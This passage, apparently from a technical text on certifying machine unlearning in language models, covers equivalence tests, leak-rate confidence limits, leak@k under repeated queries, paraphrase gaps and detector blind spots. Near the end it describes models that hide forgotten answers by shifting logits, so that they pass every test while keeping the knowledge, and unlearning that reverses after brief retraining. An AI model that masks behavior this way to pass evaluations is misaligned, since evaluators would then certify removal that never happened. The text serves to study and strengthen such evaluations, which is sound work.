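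Yang and Yeung applied TOST to the 322 unlearned versions that had passed their stronger screen. They measured each model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer, on paraphrases not used in training or unlearning. Their margin was 0.93 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. Passing the screen was poor evidence of equivalence, since only 28% of these models tested as equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts (95% interval 23% to 34%). The median gap was 1.93 nats, a factor of about 7. Some models may have failed the test because unlearning made the facts less likely than unseen ones, and others because four target facts per model provided too little data.

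### Equivalence tests on whole outputs

In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing from single rates to whole distributions. Their null hypothesis is that the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two models is at least $\theta$. They give two ways to test it from samples.

The normal version rejects when

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\big(\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2-\theta^2\big)}{\hat\sigma} < -1.645,$$

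where $N$ is the total number of outputs and $\hat\sigma$ estimates the standard deviation of the scaled MMD² estimate. This works if the true MMD is well above zero, because the estimate is then roughly normal. Near zero, its distribution has a different shape, and the usual formula for $\hat\sigma$ can come out too small. A strict margin puts the borderline models in exactly that region, so the test wrongly declares equivalence too often when the evaluator sets a demanding limit.

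The bootstrap version avoids the normal approximation. If $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ are the samples from the two models, the triangle inequality gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) \le \mathrm{MMD}(P,\hat P) + \mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,\hat Q) + \mathrm{MMD}(\hat Q,Q).$$

The middle term is the observed MMD. The outer terms are sampling errors, which the evaluator estimates by resampling each model's outputs with replacement and measuring the distance from each resample to the original sample. Let $\eta$ be the 95th percentile of the sum of the two errors across resamples. The test declares equivalence if the observed MMD plus $\eta$ is less than $\theta$.

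The extra caution means that the bootstrap test requires a wider margin than TOST. With a kernel whose only feature is whether an output leaks, the MMD is the difference in leak rates. If one model leaks in 8 of 500 outputs and the other in 5 of 500, the observed difference is 0.6 points and $\eta$ is about 1.6, so the bootstrap test can support a margin no smaller than 2.2 points, whereas TOST supported a margin of 1.8 points.

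Liu and Gandy found the same trade-off in two experiments. In the first, they compared normal distributions with slightly different means, using 200 samples and four margins. One of the two distributions was known exactly, so they used a related distance in place of MMD. The normal version had more power at every margin, but it wrongly declared equivalence too often near the boundary, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap version kept its error rate under control. In the second, they mixed images of the handwritten digit 3 into a set of 1s, which resembles a model that occasionally shows the removed behavior. Again, only the normal version declared equivalence too often. The bootstrap version is the better choice for certifying removal, since wrongly certifying a model is usually a worse mistake than failing to certify one that qualifies.

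### Choosing the margin

A margin of 0.03 in MMD means little by itself. Liu and Gandy propose choosing the smallest margin that gives the test a stated power. For 80% power against any distance up to $\theta'$, the margin is

$$\theta = \theta' + \eta_{0.95} + \eta_{0.80},$$

where $\eta_{0.95}$ is the $\eta$ defined above and $\eta_{0.80}$ is the value that the summed sampling errors exceed 20% of the time. With $\theta' = 0$, two identical models should pass at least 80% of the time. In the MMD experiments they passed almost every time, so the formula gives a wider margin than it needs to.

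This formula gives the margin a sample can support, which is different from how much residual behavior is acceptable. With the leak kernel and two models that each leak 1% of the time, the margin is about 5 points for 100 outputs per model and about 0.5 points for 10,000. An evaluator who used this margin as the limit could declare the running example's edited model equivalent to the reference just by keeping the sample small. It is better to fix the acceptable limit first, then use the formula to check whether the planned sample is large enough.

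The evaluator should base the limit on the consequences of a leak. If users ask a million relevant questions a day, an excess leak rate of 0.1 percentage points means about 1,000 extra leaks a day. The evaluator can express such a limit as an MMD by treating the edited model as a mixture. If a share $w$ of its outputs comes from the original model and the rest from the reference, its MMD from the reference is $w$ times the original model's. With the two-category kernel in the running example, the original model's MMD is 1.26, so a share of 2% corresponds to a margin of 0.025 and a leak rate of about 2.8%.

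Yang and Yeung based their margin on the variation between training runs. They rebuilt the reference several times, and the 90th percentile of the resulting shifts in individual facts was 0.93 nats. A margin below that level would fail some models that had never learned the facts. The method is more lenient where training is noisier, and the 90th percentile ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across model families. With thresholds based on this noise, they could certify at least one model in 15 of 45 settings (each a combination of a model and a random seed), and these were concentrated in the noisiest family.

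An earlier version of their criteria used a round number as the limit, allowing at most 0.5 nats of damage to facts the model was supposed to keep. The reference itself met that limit in only 11 of 45 settings. An evaluator should check that a second reference would pass any limit before adopting it.

### Limits from counting leaks

If the reference rarely leaks, the evaluator can put a limit on the edited model's leak rate directly. Suppose $n$ independent outputs contain no leak. If the true leak rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

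$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero leaks in 1,000 outputs therefore puts the upper limit at about 0.3%. By the same equation, an evaluator needs about $3/p$ outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, where $p$ is the leak rate. That is 60 outputs at a leak rate of 5% and 3,000 at 0.1%.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses the general version, the Clopper–Pearson limit. This is the leak rate at which the probability of seeing no more leaks than the evaluator saw is 5%.

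| Leaks in 1,000 outputs | 95% upper limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 5 | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.69% |
| 50 | 6.29% |

A test that allows no leaks can fail a model whose leak rate is below the limit. To show that the leak rate is below 1%, 299 clean outputs are enough, but a model that leaks 0.1% of the time has a 26% chance of leaking at least once in 299 outputs. With 473 outputs and one leak allowed, its chance of failing falls to about 8%. The evaluator must choose the number of outputs and allowed leaks before testing, because adding outputs after a leak until the result looks acceptable is another form of repeated checking.

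Some graders give partial credit, such as the share of a secret that an answer reveals. For these scores, Scholten and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to limit the probability of revealing more than any given share $x$. They add $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$, which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 outputs, to the observed frequency. The limit is at least this high even if no output reveals any of the secret, because it has to hold for every $x$ at once. If the evaluator decides in advance which share counts as a leak, the score becomes yes or no and the 0.3% limit applies.

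One study tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the books, but its sampled answers still contained correct facts. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the leak rate exceeded 10%. The true leak rates were probably lower, but the samples couldn't rule out frequent leaks on those questions.

Separate limits for many questions need a correction if they must all hold together with 95% confidence. For 400 questions with no leaks in 1,000 outputs each, the Bonferroni correction raises the upper limit on each question's leak rate from 0.3% to 0.9%.

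In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated a detector that had to recognize which of 256 training records had been deleted. For each record, it had to catch the deletion at least 90% of the time and give a false alarm at most 5% of the time for each of the other 255. After 512 trials per deletion, the observed rates met these requirements for all 256 records, but the joint confidence limits met them for none. The detector's true error rates stayed the same as the number of trials increased, but the confidence limits met the requirements for about 70% of the records with 2,048 trials per deletion and for all of them with 4,096.

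### When users can ask again

A low leak rate per answer may still be too high if users can repeat a question. If each answer leaks with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 64 tries, that chance is about 17% at a leak rate of 0.3% and 96% at the edited model's rate of 5%.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn this into a measure. For a yes-or-no score, leak@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to a question leaks. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers leak, they estimate it by

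$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 2 of 200 answers leak, the estimated chance of at least one leak in $k = 64$ answers, called leak@64, is 54%. Checking a single batch of 64 answers for leaks would also be correct on average, but the result would vary more. On three benchmarks, leak@k rose sharply with $k$ for nearly all existing unlearning methods.

The evaluator should compare leak@k for the model being tested and for the never-trained reference, because the reference can leak too. If it leaks in 1% of its answers, it has a 47% chance of leaking at least once in 64. Reisizadeh and colleagues, for example, asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. The retrained model produced gibberish under greedy decoding, but the most revealing of its 64 sampled answers gave the correct number, 669. That model would fail a rule that forbids any leak in 64 answers.

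The average leak rate isn't enough to calculate leak@k over a set of questions. If a 5% leak rate is spread evenly across the questions, 64 tries per question reveal 96% of the answers. If the model always leaks on one question in 20 and never on the others, the same 64 tries reveal only 5%.

### Prompts outside the test

A limit on residual behavior holds only for prompts from the source that was sampled. A thousand clean answers to one question don't limit how often the model leaks on a paraphrase. If the evaluator draws 100 prompts at random and gets ten clean answers to each, the sample size for a claim about new prompts is 100, not 1,000. The evaluator can then claim that at most about 3% of such prompts would produce any leaks in ten answers.

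*The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes certification through a readout function, which turns a model's response to an input into a single number. It recommends this as more practical than comparing distributions of whole models, but the resulting guarantee covers only the readouts the evaluator chose.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, tested how far results on a forget set carry over to related text. Their forget sets were a fantasy novel, toxic comments and material related to biological weapons. For each one, they built a surrogate set of 100 sentences in three steps:

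1. Fine-tune the original model on the forget set.
2. Generate sentences and rephrase them repeatedly, favoring words that this fine-tuning made more likely and pushing the sentences' embeddings away from those of the forget set.
3. Keep only fluent sentences that the fine-tuning made clearly more likely and that are far enough from the forget set.

They applied two unlearning methods to three language models and scored the results with seven common measures of forgetting. In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average scores on the forget set and the surrogate differed by more than half a standard deviation. In 68 of those 77, the surrogate looked less forgotten. These gaps were most common for the novel, with 38 in 42 comparisons, compared with 22 for biological weapons and 17 for toxic comments.

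This is good evidence that a score on the forget set doesn't predict the score on related text. It is weaker evidence of residual behavior, because Jia and colleagues had no reference model that was never trained on the novel. The models themselves helped write the surrogate sentences, so a model that had never seen the novel might also assign them high probability.

Yang and Yeung did have a reference and found the same kind of gap. Some unlearned models closely matched the reference on the wording used in training and unlearning. But on new paraphrases, their loss on the target facts averaged 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. Methods that reduce the probability of particular sentences did worst, and the screen on paraphrases rejected 77% to 87% of the models they produced. This is another reason to withhold some prompts from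 the developer.

### Differences that the chosen measurements miss

Even with the right prompts, an evaluator may measure the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues checked this with 502 image classifiers trained on two datasets, one of pets and one of aircraft. They retrained models with one chosen image left out of each, so they knew which image was missing. They then tried to detect the missing image from the model's response to it.

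For the pet images, the test started with the 36 directions in the model's activations that determine its predictions and gradually expanded to all 512. For 7.8% of the target images, the detector found the deletion only when it used more than those 36 directions. It needed 256 directions to detect the deletion of an English cocker spaniel image, and it never detected the deletion of an American bulldog image. If a detector can't distinguish a model that was never trained on an image from one that was, it can't show whether unlearning worked for that image.

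These cases are less certain than they look, partly because each detection rests on a single retrained model. For the spaniel, the detector gave false alarms on 2 of 50 models trained on the image. That 4% rate is within the study's 5% limit, but the 95% upper confidence limit on it is 12%. Even with no false alarms in 50 models, the upper limit would be 5.8%.

A simpler experiment shows that how an evaluator summarizes outputs can matter as much as access to the model's internals. Luo and colleagues trained small models to generate 256 combinations of 16 colors and 16 shapes, then retrained them with one combination left out. Given 1,020 outputs per trial, a detector that counted color–shape pairs identified all 256 deletions, while one that counted colors and shapes separately in the same outputs could not reliably identify any. The Hamming kernel similarly loses information about word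 combinations.

A detector that has not been tested on partial removal may also report it as complete removal, for example when a request covers two records and the unlearning method removes only one. Using 16 records, Luo and colleagues looked for the best possible linear score for recognizing that both records in a pair were gone. When they compared complete removal only with the removal of unrelated pairs, the strongest false signal was 14% of the true one. When they also included models that had lost just one of the two records, it was at least 43%. An evaluator should therefore include partial removals when measuring a detector's error rates.

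### Behavior that returns after further training

All these limits describe the model as it was during the test. Yang and Yeung built models that hide an answer without removing it, by subtracting 10 from the raw scores (logits) for the words of the forgotten answers. In 12 of 45 settings, these models passed every test that ran the model without training it further.

A limit based on counting leaks would have the same weakness. If the original model gives a one-word answer 90% of the time, subtracting 10 from that word's logit lowers the leak rate to about 0.04%. A sample of 1,000 outputs will then contain no leaks about two times in three. In that case, the evaluator would correctly report an upper limit of 0.3% on the leak rate, even though adding the 10 back would restore the original answer.

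Further training can also undo an edit. Dorna and colleagues' retraining experiment suggested that an unlearned model may recover the forgotten material faster than a reference model learns it. Jia and colleagues approximate this relearning by using a small part of the forget set to estimate how unlearning changed the weights, then reversing that change. After they did this to a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the novel it was supposed to have forgotten scored much like the text it was meant to keep. They suspect that unlearning had never really worked on that model.

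To bound this risk, the evaluator can give the edited model and the reference the same brief training, then run an equivalence test on their leak rates. A fixed threshold without a reference is unreliable here. Yang and Yeung retrained models on the forgotten facts and measured how far they ended up from the original model on other text. Even the never-trained reference stayed within the paper's limit of 0.5 nats in only 7 of 45 settings. Any capable model will learn a fact with enough training, so the claim also has to state how much further training it covers and on what data.
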